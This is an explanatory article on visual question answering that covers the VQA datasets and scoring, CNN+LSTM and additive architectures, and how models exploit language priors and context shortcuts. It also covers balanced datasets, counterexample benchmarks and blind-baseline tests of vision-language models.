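# Visual question answering architectures, their shortcuts, and what happens when the image changes

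## What visual question answering is and what counts as a shortcut

In visual question answering (VQA), a system takes an image and a natural-language question about it, such as "How many bikes are there?" or "What kind of cheese is on the pizza?", and returns an answer, usually a word or two long. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task, in which people ask whatever they like, and released a dataset that became one of the most widely used in the field. Its intended users were intelligence analysts and visually impaired people who want to know about their surroundings.

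The task appealed to researchers partly because it draws on many abilities. Counting bikes takes object detection, naming the cheese takes fine-grained recognition, and "Is this a vegetarian pizza?" takes some knowledge of food. Scoring is also easy because about 89% of the answers in the 2015 dataset are single words, so a program can compare a model's answer with the human ones. But most of the trouble with VQA models starts because a one-word answer can be right for many reasons, and the score measures only whether it is right.

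### Photographs, questions and ten answers

The photographs come from COCO (Common Objects in Context). *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes the collection, which has 328,000 images, largely from Flickr. Crowd workers marked 2.5 million instances of 91 types of everyday objects, such as dogs, chairs and people. Lin and colleagues wanted cluttered, ordinary scenes rather than tidy pictures of one object, so they searched for pairs of things ("dog + car"). The images have 7.7 labeled objects each on average. This makes COCO good material for questions, but it also means that objects tend to appear alongside the things they are usually found with.

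The 2015 dataset, now known as VQA v1, has 204,721 COCO images and 614,163 questions, three per image. Crowd workers wrote the questions, with instructions to imagine a smart robot and ask something that would stump it but that any human could answer from the picture. Ten other workers answered each question. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) built VQA v2 from v1 in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. It has about 1.1 million image-question pairs and 13 million answers on some 200,000 COCO images. For most questions, it adds a similar image with a different answer, which makes the answer harder to guess from the question alone.

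Ten people often disagree. Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*, found that all ten gave the same answer for only 35% of the v1 validation questions and 33% of those in v2. The standard score therefore counts votes:

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

Under this formula, an answer earns full credit if at least three people gave it. To keep machine scores comparable with human ones, the official evaluation applies the formula to every set of nine annotators out of the ten and averages the ten results, according to VQA's *Results Format Overview*. Before matching, it also lowercases the text, drops articles and turns number words into digits, so "Two" and "2" count as the same answer.

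Jolly and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with a question about how the vegetables in a picture are being cut. Four people answered "diced", two "cubed", two "squares" and one "with knife". To score a model that answers "cubed", we leave out one annotator at a time, which gives ten sets of nine. In eight of them both votes for "cubed" remain and the answer scores 2/3; in the other two only one vote remains and it scores 1/3. The average is (8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 60%. "Diced" scores 100% and "with knife" 30%. An answer with exactly three votes scores 90%, not the 100% that the simple formula gives.

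Under this scoring, a model earns full credit for answering "yes" if four of the ten people said "yes", even if the other six said "no". On some questions, no answer has four votes, so even the best answer earns only partial credit and no model can reach 100% on the whole dataset. People who had both the question and the image scored 83.3% on v1, which is a fairer comparison than 100% for the early models, most of which scored between 50% and 70%.

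### From input to answer

Given a photograph of two people on a court and the question "What sport is being played?", the best model in the 2015 study by Agrawal and colleagues first processes the image and the question separately.

The image goes through a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small grids of learned weights across the picture. Each grid responds to one visual pattern wherever it occurs, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. Agrawal and colleagues used a network already trained to classify objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. They removed its final classifying layer and used the 4,096 numbers that fed into it as a summary of the image. The question goes through an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes the words in order and updates a stored vector at each one, so its final state depends on the whole question.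 The model converts the two summaries to the same length, multiplies them number by number and passes the product to a classifier.

The classifier picks an answer from a fixed list of those that occurred most often in the data, rather than composing one. The 2015 list had 1,000 entries and covered 82.67% of the human answers in the training and validation sets. *Towards Causal VQA* (Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz, 2019), which later tested several kinds of VQA model on the same image edits, used 3,000. (Vedika Agarwal is not the Aishwarya Agrawal of the VQA dataset.) The model cannot give a correct answer that is missing from the list, however well it processes the image.

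For each entry on the list the classifier computes a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the scores, the probability of answer k is

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the only possible answers were three sports, with scores of 3 for tennis, 1 for baseball and 0 for soccer, softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the model would answer "tennis". During training, a second function, the cross-entropy loss, measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Here the loss is 0.17 if the correct answer is tennis and 2.17 if it is baseball. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over many examples.

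The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct answer. If the words "what sport" are enough to raise the probability of "tennis", and tennis is often correct, the loss falls whether or not the model used the image. After cataloguing the faults of several models in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) write that the odd behaviors are in some sense "correct", because the training objective exists to capture the statistics of the dataset.

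The design just described is a CNN+LSTM model, which turns the whole image into one vector and the question into another, joins them and classifies the result. An attention model weights the regions of the image by their relevance to the question before it answers. A module network splits the question into steps and runs a small neural module for each. A vision-language model (VLM), the newest of the four families, connects a pretrained language model to an image encoder and generates its answer as text, so it needs no fixed list of answers. The 2019 comparison by Agarwal and colleagues covers one model from each of the first three families.

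### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a regularity in the training data that lets a model answer correctly on that data without using the evidence the question asks about. It may involve only the words or the image as well.

A language prior is the distribution of answers given only the question, p(answer | question). Goyal and colleagues report that in VQA v1, "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", so a model could get that share right without seeing the image by always answering "tennis". The prior is a property of the dataset and is harmless in itself, but it becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it instead of the image.

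A model takes a context shortcut when it infers the answer from objects or scenery in the image that the question does not ask about. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched the VQA v2 training set for simple rules that predict an answer from a few question words and a few detected objects. One rule is that if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, the answer is "tennis". It applies to 667 training questions and is right on 98.05% of them. It fails when the question is "What sport field is in the background?" and the photograph shows a racket in front of a soccer field.

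Two trained models, UpDown and ViLBERT, answered "tennis" to that question, while a model given only the question answered "baseball". The wrong answer "tennis" therefore probably came from the racket rather than the wording, though one picture is not enough to be sure.

A racket is excellent evidence of tennis, and the rule linking the two has 98% accuracy. Dancette and colleagues still call the rule a shortcut, which they grant is counterintuitive, because it ignores word order, where things are in the image and how they relate to one another. It therefore cannot distinguish a question about the game in front from a question about the field behind. We can accept this reasoning, but it implies that whether an object is evidence or mere context depends on the question. The racket bears directly on "What sport is she playing?" and not at all on what lies in the background. Neither a correct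 answer nor the use of the racket is therefore enough to show whether a model took a shortcut.

### Why ordinary test accuracy misses them

Machine-learning researchers usually shuffle their data, train on one part and test on the rest. This test exposes a model that has only memorized its training examples, because the test examples are new, but it doesn't expose a shortcut, because the regularity behind the shortcut holds in both parts.

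In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When they broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape. Classifying by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) fit the original pictures equally well, so no number of further pictures of the same sort could have distinguished these three rules.

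VQA data has a similar but less clean structure. The racket rule is right on 288 (98.97%) of the 291 validation questions it applies to. A model that answered all 291 correctly would get only three more questions right than one that always followed the rule, which is too small a difference to show up in average accuracy over a validation set of about 214,000 questions.

Collecting more data in the same way does not help much either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that large datasets still contain systematic biases, many of which reflect how the world is, such as the fact that cows mostly stand on grass. One of two ways to address this is to score the rare exceptions already in the test set separately, as Dancette and colleagues do with the questions on which their rules fail. The other is to test on data that differ from the training data in some known respect.

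### Four ways in which test data can differ

A difference of that sort is a distribution shift, and which shortcuts it exposes depends on what has changed.

Answer frequencies can change while the kind of photograph stays the same. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) redistributed the VQA questions between training and test so that the common answers to each type of question differ between the two. In their version of VQA v1, the most frequent answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. A model that answers from the language prior will be wrong most of the time on this test.

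The objects in an image can change. Geirhos and colleagues cite image classifiers that recognize cows on grassland but fail on a cow on a beach. In VQA, objects can be changed by editing the image. Agarwal and colleagues erased objects from COCO photographs, and in one photograph, removing some glass vases changed all three of their models' answers about what the shelves were made of, even though the shelves, also glass, were still there. This kind of shift affects context shortcuts but may leave the language prior intact, because the question has not changed.

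A change of visual style alters how an image looks but keeps its content, as when a drawing replaces a photograph. The clearest example comes from object classification, where Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks label a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant, because they rely on texture and largely ignore overall shape. A VQA model that takes its image features from such a network could well inherit this weakness, but the cat example does not test whether it does.

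Finally, familiar things can appear in unfamiliar combinations. In an example from the 2016 analysis by Agrawal and colleagues, a CNN+LSTM model was asked the color of some green safety cones and answered incorrectly. Its training data included cones and the color green but no green cones, and the closest training questions all had the answer "orange".

The categories can overlap. In the cone example, a model that answers "orange" may be failing to combine two concepts or may be repeating the usual answer for cones. But a test for one of these failures can miss the other. Agrawal and colleagues (2017) discuss an earlier re-division of VQA v1 that tests models on new combinations of familiar concepts. Because the answers to each type of question kept nearly the same frequencies in training and test, a model that relied on the language prior could still do well on it.

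## What can be answered from the question and dataset statistics

The simplest shortcut is to ignore the image. A blind model, which receives only the question, can do well wherever the wording makes one answer likely. A model that also receives the image should do better. How strongly training pushes it to beat the blind model depends on how much the image adds to what the question already reveals about the answer, which can be measured exactly using information theory.

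### What the image is worth to the training loss

Write Q for the question, V for the image and A for the correct answer. A blind model has to give the same probabilities whatever the image is. Take all the examples with one particular question q, and let p(a | q) be the share of them whose answer is a. If the model gives answer a the probability m(a | q), its average cross-entropy loss on these examples is

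−Σ_a p(a | q) log m(a | q) = −Σ_a p(a | q) log p(a | q) + Σ_a p(a | q) log [p(a | q) / m(a | q)]

The first term on the right does not depend on the model. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when m equals p (a result known as Gibbs' inequality). So the best blind model is one whose output is exactly the language prior, and its average loss over all questions is the conditional entropy H(A | Q), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known. The same argument applies to a model that has the image as well. The best such model outputs p(a | q, v), and its loss is H(A | Q, V). The difference between the two losses is

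H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between answer and image given the question, which measures how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) proves this for vision-language models, but the proof does not depend on the architecture. It needs only a model flexible enough to output either distribution. For any VQA model trained with cross-entropy, whether it has attention, modules or neither, the maximum average gain from using the image is this conditional mutual information.

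Suppose a dataset asks "What color is the banana?" many times, 90% of the bananas are yellow, the rest are green, and the image always settles the matter. A model that looks can bring its loss down to zero. The best blind model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, which put the loss in bits, its average loss is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

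Looking therefore saves 0.47 bits per question. If half the bananas were green, it would save 1 bit. (A bit is about 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units of the earlier softmax example.)

About 70% of that reduction in loss comes from the green tenth of the bananas, because the blind model's loss is 3.32 bits on a green banana but only 0.15 bits on a yellow one. If only 1% of the bananas were green, using the image would reduce the average loss by just 0.08 bits.

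Ahmed and colleagues conclude that when the gap is small, the training loss cannot identify whether a model uses the image. Strictly, that is true only when the gap is zero, because with any positive gap the model that uses the image has the lower loss, and a perfect optimizer would find it. But real training is imperfect, and when the gap is small, the result depends heavily on chance and on which route is easier to learn. For vision-language models, Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the pretrained language model starts out close to the best text-only answer, which leaves little error for the visual part to correct. This is a hypothesis about how training proceeds and does not follow from the proof.

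The same subtraction applies to shortcuts that use only part of the image. Let S be a list of the objects in the image. The loss of the best model that uses only the question and S exceeds the minimum by I(A; V | Q, S). The racket rule from the last section is right on 98.05% of the training questions it covers. If the exceptions all had the same answer, using the rest of the image would lower the loss of a model that already followed the rule by only about 0.14 bits per question.

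### Blind baselines on VQA v1

Agrawal and colleagues published blind baselines with VQA v1 in 2015. Answering "yes" to every question scored 29.7%. Giving the most common answer for each question type, as determined by the question's opening words, scored 37.5%. An LSTM given the whole question but no image scored 50.4%. Adding the image to this network produced their best CNN+LSTM model, which scored 57.8%. A model given the image but no question scored 28.1%, slightly worse than always answering "yes".

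Adding the image raised overall accuracy by about seven points. The gain came mostly from questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number, where accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.1%. Accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.5% on yes/no questions and from 34.7% to 36.8% on number questions. The image lowered accuracy on some types of question. In a breakdown by opening words, accuracy on "how many" questions was 43.8% without image features and 40.3% with them.

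People who answered without the image scored 40.8%, almost ten points below the blind LSTM. The two scores come from different portions of the test data, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. The people presumably knew far more about bananas and fire hydrants than the LSTM had learned, but they had no practice on this dataset. They could not have known, for example, that "2" made up 26% of its number answers.

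Some of these regularities reflect the world, and others reflect how the crowd workers wrote the questions. The workers could see the picture, and people who can see a clock tower are much more likely to ask whether there is one. Goyal and colleagues report that 98% of the v1 questions beginning "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes". For questions that begin "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading further scores 87%.

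### Balanced pairs in VQA v2

VQA v2 was an attempt to make answers hard to guess from the question alone. As Goyal and colleagues point out, this requires the answers to each question to vary. In the terms used above, H(A | Q) has to rise, because the image can add no more information than the question leaves open. Balancing answers only across the whole dataset would not have been enough, because "yes" and "no" could be equally common overall while the answer to "Is there a clock" was still nearly always "yes".

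For each image, question and answer in v1, a crowd worker saw the 24 most similar images, as measured by CNN features, and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. ("What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if there is a woman in the picture.) Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen image. A blind model gives the same answer to both images in a pair, so it gets at least one of them wrong. If every question came in such a pair, looking at the image would reduce uncertainty about the answer by one bit, as in the example of the half-green bananas.

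The procedure did not always work. For 22% of the questions, workers reported that none of the 24 images was suitable. Sometimes the object was so small that similar-looking pictures did not contain it, and sometimes the alternative answer was too rare. Goyal and colleagues give the example "What color is the banana?", for which workers had to find a banana that was not yellow. In about 9% of cases, the most common new answer was the same as the old one. Balancing therefore tends to fail when one answer is much more common than others in the real world, which is also when the prior is most useful to a blind model. Even so, the average entropy of the answers within each question type rose by 56%.

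Goyal and colleagues tested a blind LSTM, the CNN+LSTM model of 2015 and two attention models, HieCoAtt and MCB, on both datasets. The results in the third column below come from training on a balanced set about as large as the original, so a gain there does not simply reflect more data.

| Model | Train v1, test v1 | Train v1, test v2 | Train half of v2, test v2 | Train all of v2, test v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
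| Blind LSTM | 48.2% | 41.4% | 41.5% | 43.0% |
| CNN+LSTM | 54.4% | 47.6% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1% | 50.3% | 51.9% | 54.6% |
| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

All four models trained on v1 lost six or seven points when tested on v2. Goyal and colleagues take this as confirmation that the models had been exploiting language priors. The simplest reading is that the models lost the points they had gained from the old answer frequencies. The similar images in each v2 pair could also make the test visually harder, but that would not affect a blind model, and the blind LSTM lost 6.8 points, about as much as the CNN+LSTM model and HieCoAtt and slightly more than MCB. The losses were largest on yes/no questions, where MCB fell from 81.2% to 70.4%.

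Retraining on balanced data improved the models that use images but barely helped the blind LSTM. With training sets of similar size, MCB's lead over the blind LSTM grew from 12.8 to 14.6 points, and the CNN+LSTM model's from 6.2 to 7.8. Balanced data seems to have led the models to use the image slightly more.

People chose the image pairs because the answers differed, but HieCoAtt trained on v1 gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in 13.5%. After training on v2, it still gave the same answer in 49.4% of pairs and got both right in only 17.7%.

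### Shortcuts that survive balancing

Balancing flattens p(answer | question), but not the distribution of answers given both the question and the objects in the image. Suppose a worker pairs a tennis photograph with a baseball photograph for the question "What sport is this?". A model that sees only the question can do no better than 50% on this pair. But a model that only checks for rackets and bats gets both images right, because the objects change with the sport.

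The racket rule of Dancette and colleagues is a shortcut of this kind. To find such rules, they listed the question words, detected objects and answer of each training example, then used an algorithm to search the lists for frequent combinations. They kept a rule if it covered at least about eight training examples and was right on at least 30% of them. If several rules had the same words and objects but different answers, they kept only the most reliable rule. They also dropped a longer rule if a shorter one gave the same answer more reliably.

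This left about 1.12 million rules, more than twice the number of training examples, because many rules overlap. About 50,000 use only words and 77,000 use only objects. The rest, roughly 90%, combine the two. One rule that uses only words predicts "white" if the question contains "what", "color", "is" and "snow". It is right on 95.65% of the validation questions it covers, but wrong on one about the color of a snow suit, which was pink. A combined rule predicts "wii" if the question contains "what", "they" and "playing" and there is a controller in the picture.

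Dancette and colleagues built a test, VQA-CounterExamples (VQA-CE), from the questions where these rules fail. Researchers can use it to evaluate any model already trained on VQA v2 without retraining the model. Existing models did much worse on these questions than on the full validation set. Methods designed to reduce bias often lowered overall accuracy without improving results much on the counterexamples.

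Low accuracy on counterexamples does not quite prove that a model follows the rules, because the counterexamples are unusual questions about unusual scenes, and a model that used no shortcuts might also answer them poorly. Stronger evidence is that the predictions of several rules correlated highly with those of the models, and that the models tended to be wrong where these rules were wrong, as we would expect if they had learned something close to the rules.

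VQA-CE pools all its counterexamples, so a single score does not reveal which kind of shortcut is to blame. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, separate nine kinds. Their benchmark, VQA-VS, has a test set for each:

| Basis of the shortcut | Example: the material of the wall behind a bed |
|---|---|
| Question type | "what type of" |
| Keyword | "material" |
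| Pair of keywords | "material" + "wall" |
| Question type and keyword | "what type of" + "material" |
| Object in the image | chair |
| Pair of objects | chair + bed |
| Question type and object | "what type of" + chair |
| Keyword and object | "material" + chair |
| Question type, keyword and object | "what type of" + "material" + chair |

In this example, the shortcut in the last row would lead a model to name the usual material of chairs, though the question is about a wall. To choose the keyword for a question with answer a, Si and colleagues score each word w outside the question type by

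MI(w, a) = log [f(w, a) / (f(w) × f(a) / K)]

where f(w), f(a) and f(w, a) count the examples that contain the word, the answer and both, and K is the number of examples. The score is high when word and answer occur together more often than they would by chance. They pick the object in a similar way. Since the choice depends on the correct answer, it serves to sort the test questions, and a model has no access to it.

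Si and colleagues then group the test questions that share, say, a keyword, and look for groups in which some answers dominate. For example, a group of 100 questions about bananas might have the answers "yellow" (85), "green" (10) and "brown" (5). The entropy of these answers is 47% of what it would be if all three were equally common. The group counts as imbalanced because this is below the 90% threshold. An answer counts as rare if it has fewer than 1.2 times the average number of questions per answer. The average here is 33.3, so the cutoff is 40, and the 15 questions with "green" and "brown" go into the test set for keyword shortcuts. The actual test sets contain 23,816 questions for the question-type shortcut and 42,806 for pairs of objects.

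LMH, a method for reducing bias, had done well on VQA-CP, the re-division of VQA described in the last section, where the language prior is misleading. On VQA-VS, it outperformed UpDn, the model it was built on, in only a few of the nine test sets. Suppressing one shortcut may therefore leave the others in place. Good results on all nine sets would be better evidence that a model answers as intended, but would not prove it, because the sets cover only the kinds of shortcut that Si and colleagues thought to include.

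### Blind tests of vision-language models

The blind LSTM of 2015 learned almost entirely from the VQA training set. A vision-language model contains a language model already trained on enormous amounts of text, so it may answer a question without the image for reasons unrelated to the benchmark. The usual blind test today is to withhold the image from a trained model and count the questions it still answers correctly. This score combines the effects of patterns learned from the benchmark and knowledge gained from other text, which call for different remedies.

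*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shortcuts that rely on general knowledge from patterns peculiar to one benchmark, which a model can learn only from examples. A model can often answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" from general knowledge of appliances. But in VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of indoor videos, the answer to over half the counting questions is "2". In another benchmark, CV-Bench, 64 of the questions about which of two objects is closer mention books, and books are the closer object in 60 of them.

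Brown and colleagues' Test-set Stress-Test measures how much a model can gain from patterns in the text of a benchmark's test set. They divide the test questions into five parts, train a text-only language model (Qwen2-7B) on the questions and answers in four of them, and score it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. They then subtract the score that the same model gets without this training, to exclude what it already knew. For comparison, they also gave the multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, without the images.

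| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, untrained | Qwen2-7B, trained on the other parts | Gain (points) | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0% (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

(The gains come from unrounded scores. The Qwen scores mostly average the probability given to the correct option, so they are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's accuracy.)

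VSI-Bench uses questions generated from templates, and the small model learned a lot from them. It learned next to nothing from the test set of MMMU, which consists of college-level questions from many subjects, yet GPT-4o got more than half of those questions right blind. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's success on MMMU comes mostly from pretrained knowledge. Consistent with this, blind scores on MMMU rise with the size of the language model inside a vision-language model, while on VSI-Bench they stay flat. The conclusion is tentative, because a stronger model than Qwen2-7B might have found patterns in MMMU that this one missed, and under a different scoring rule the gain was 5.4 points instead of −0.7. "Pretrained knowledge" may also include not only knowledge of the subject but test questions that a model came across in its training text.

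An ordinary blind test, which withholds the image, can miss patterns that a model could learn from a benchmark's questions and answers. MMStar is a benchmark of questions chosen to require vision. Without training on either benchmark, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, both close to chance. When it was trained on some of each benchmark's questions and tested on others, its scores rose by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

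A model can learn these patterns without seeing the test set if its training data came from the same source. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 without it. They then used hand-written filters to remove the 54% of test questions that seemed easiest to guess. On the remaining questions, training raised the score by 17.4 points with video and by 11.7 without it. Some of the improvement did depend on the video, but it was hard to tell how much from the original benchmark.

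Larger and newer models also do well without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. They sent the questions without the images and did not mention that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with the medical benchmarks toward the top of that range.

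These percentages don't account for guessing, so they overstate how much the models got from the text. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions (47.9%) correctly without images and 76.0% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. But Asadi and colleagues used questions with four options, on which random guessing scores 25%. Counting only accuracy above chance, GPT-5.1 kept about 45%. That is still a lot for a benchmark whose designers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve.

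Asadi and colleagues also give an example of learned patterns. They trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on the public questions of ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test, it beat all the frontier models they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The language model they started from predates ReXVQA by a year, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers. But the trained model had seen over half a million practice questions of the same kind, which the radiologists presumably had not. The result shows that a model can get a top score on this benchmark without X-rays, though it is weak evidence about who is better at reading them.

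### What a blind score leaves open

A blind score measures how much a model can do without the image, so these results do not show that the models ignore the images they are given. A model that can guess that a banana is yellow may still use the image when there is one. It would give the same answer either way, so we cannot tell from accuracy whether it used the image. Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim models never use images.

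Their own data contain good evidence that at least one model does use the images. They removed from MMMU-Pro every question that GPT-5.1 or either of the Gemini models had answered correctly without the images, which left 428. If GPT-5.1 had been ignoring the images, it should have repeated its wrong answers and scored close to zero on these, apart from some luck, since its answers can vary between runs. With the images it scored 67.1%. When they did the same with MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% on the full benchmark to 15.4% on the remaining questions, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The images seem to have helped it very little there, so the same model may use images well on one benchmark and poorly on another.

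A model's score without the image also depends partly on the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues note that ordinary training data always include a relevant image, so the training loss does not constrain what a model does without one. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They suggest that the model works in two distinct modes, but acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism.

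Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, add that a response alone cannot show whether the model used the image it was given, so they instead check whether it gives the same answer in similar words without the image. They propose two ways a model might answer without visual evidence. It may go straight from the text to the answer, or it may form an internal representation of an absent image and answer from that. Removing telltale wording from benchmarks would help with the first but probably not the second. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could often identify which responses stayed much the same without the image. This makes the proposal worth pursuing, but they leave it to later work to test whether the two mechanisms are real.

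A model that scores poorly without images may still rely on a shortcut when it has them, such as answering "tennis" whenever the image contains a racket. A blind test cannot detect this shortcut because it depends on the image. To detect it, researchers have to test the model on an image that contains a racket but for which "tennis" is the wrong answer.

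## CNN+LSTM models and their reliance on the question

A CNN+LSTM model combines the image and the question only once, just before the classifier, and how it combines them limits what it can learn. A model that only adds a score from the image to a score from the question cannot reliably answer both "Is there a dog?" and "Is there a cat?", however much data it trains on. Other ways of combining them remove this limit, but the model may still answer mostly from the question.

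### The 2015 model in formulas

Agrawal and colleagues called their best model of 2015 "deeper LSTM Q + norm I", after its two-layer LSTM for the question Q and its normalized features for the image I. The 4,096 image features, here written x, come from a CNN called VGGNet. The model divides x by its length ‖x‖, and a layer of learned weights then reduces it to 1,024 numbers:

v = tanh(W_v x/‖x‖ + b_v)

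The tanh function maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. VGGNet's weights stay fixed, so VQA training can change how the model uses the 4,096 numbers but not what they measure.

On the question side, each word enters the LSTM as a vector of 300 numbers. Each of the LSTM's two layers keeps a hidden state h, which is its output, and a cell state c, which carries information across many words. Both have 512 numbers. After the last word, the model joins the four states end to end and reduces the resulting 2,048 numbers to 1,024:

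q = tanh(W_q [c₁; h₁; c₂; h₂] + b_q)

It then multiplies the two vectors number by number (written ⊙) and computes the scores and probabilities of the 1,000 possible answers:

z = W(v ⊙ q) + b,  p = softmax(z)

The 2015 paper describes the classifier in two ways. The diagram's caption describes one fully connected layer before the softmax, as in this formula, but the main text describes two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The 2016 analysis of the same model also describes a single layer.

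Papers also differ on how much the normalization step matters. *A Focused Dynamic Attention Model for Visual Question Answering* (2016) calls it crucial to the model's results, but in Agrawal and colleagues' own test, leaving it out lowered the score by only 0.16 points. It may matter more in other designs. *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) found it crucial especially for models that concatenate or add the two vectors, perhaps because large image features can outweigh the question in a sum.

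### A simpler model that adds its evidence

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Baseline for Visual Question Answering*, built a model called iBOWIMG that has no LSTM. It represents the question as a bag of words, which records which words occur but not their order. The image features come from another CNN, GoogLeNet. The model concatenates the word features x_w and the image features x_v, which means it places one after the other in a single longer vector, and applies one linear layer and a softmax. Multiplying a concatenated vector by a matrix is the same as multiplying each part by its own block of the matrix and adding the results, so the scores are

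r = M_w x_w + M_v x_v

This model scored 55.7% on VQA v1, only two points below the deeper LSTM model and ahead of a 2015 model with a one-layer LSTM (53.7%). (It could choose among 5,216 answers rather than 1,000, which may have helped a little.)

Because each score is a sum, we can see exactly how much comes from each side. Zhou and colleagues give the scores for two questions about one picture, apparently of a baseball game:

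| Question | Answer | From the image | From the words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are people doing | flying kites | 1.64 | 11.22 | 12.86 |
| What are people doing | playing baseball | 3.18 | 9.20 | 12.38 |
| Where is the place | field | 3.05 | 7.58 | 10.63 |
| Where is the place | park | 2.96 | 6.73 | 9.69 |

For the first question, the image contributed 1.54 more to "playing baseball" than to "flying kites", but the words contributed 2.02 more to "flying kites", so the model gave that answer. Sometimes the image does determine the answer. For another picture, with the question "what are they doing", the words alone favored "playing wii", but the image contributed 2.01 to "playing baseball", which was enough for the model to choose that correct answer.

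The top three answers based on the image alone, for the picture in the table, are "baseball" (4.74), "batting" (4.44) and "glove" (4.12). They are the same for both questions because the image term does not depend on the question.

### Why a sum cannot handle both the dog and the cat

Write the score of answer a as f_a(q) + g_a(v), where the first term depends only on the question and the second only on the image. Under softmax, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no" is the difference between their scores:

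log [p(yes) / p(no)] = F(q) + G(v)

where F = f_yes − f_no and G = g_yes − g_no. If we replace image v₁ with image v₂, the log odds change by G(v₂) − G(v₁). The question has dropped out, so the new image multiplies the odds of "yes" by the same factor whether the question is "Is there a dog?", "Is there a cat?" or "Is it raining?".

Now take an image A that contains only a dog and an image B that contains only a cat. To answer both questions correctly for both images, the model needs

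F(dog) + G(A) > 0 and F(cat) + G(B) > 0

F(dog) + G(B) < 0 and F(cat) + G(A) < 0

Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives F(dog) + F(cat) + G(A) + G(B) > 0. Adding the two in the second line shows that the same sum is less than zero. No choice of weights can satisfy all four inequalities, so the model gets at most three of the four answers right. More data, a better CNN, or an LSTM in place of the bag of words won't help as long as the model still adds the two scores.

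The limit matters much less for questions such as "What sport is this?". The words can raise the scores of all sports and the image can raise the scores of everything related to tennis, so "tennis" gets the highest total. The 2015 results, broken down by the opening words of the question, fit this explanation. Adding image features to a bag-of-words model raised accuracy from 38.0% to 81.1% on "what sport" questions and from 23.1% to 59.7% on "what animal" questions, but lowered it slightly, from 70.8% to 69.9%, on questions beginning "is the".

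### How a product or a hidden layer removes the limit

Suppose one number in v is +1 if the image contains a dog and −1 if not, and another does the same for cats. Let q be (1, 0) for the dog question and (0, 1) for the cat question. If the classifier adds up the products v_i q_i, the dog question gives +1 for image A and −1 for image B, and the cat question gives the reverse, so all four answers are correct. Multiplication works here because it shows whether two inputs agree. As *Feature-wise transformations* (2018) points out, two numbers with the same sign give a larger product than two with opposite signs.

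Concatenation can also work if there is a hidden layer between the joined vector and the scores. With features that are 1 for present and 0 for absent, a hidden unit that computes max(0, v_dog + q_dog − 1) is active only if the image contains a dog and the question is about dogs. A second unit does the same for cats, and the classifier answers "yes" if either is active.

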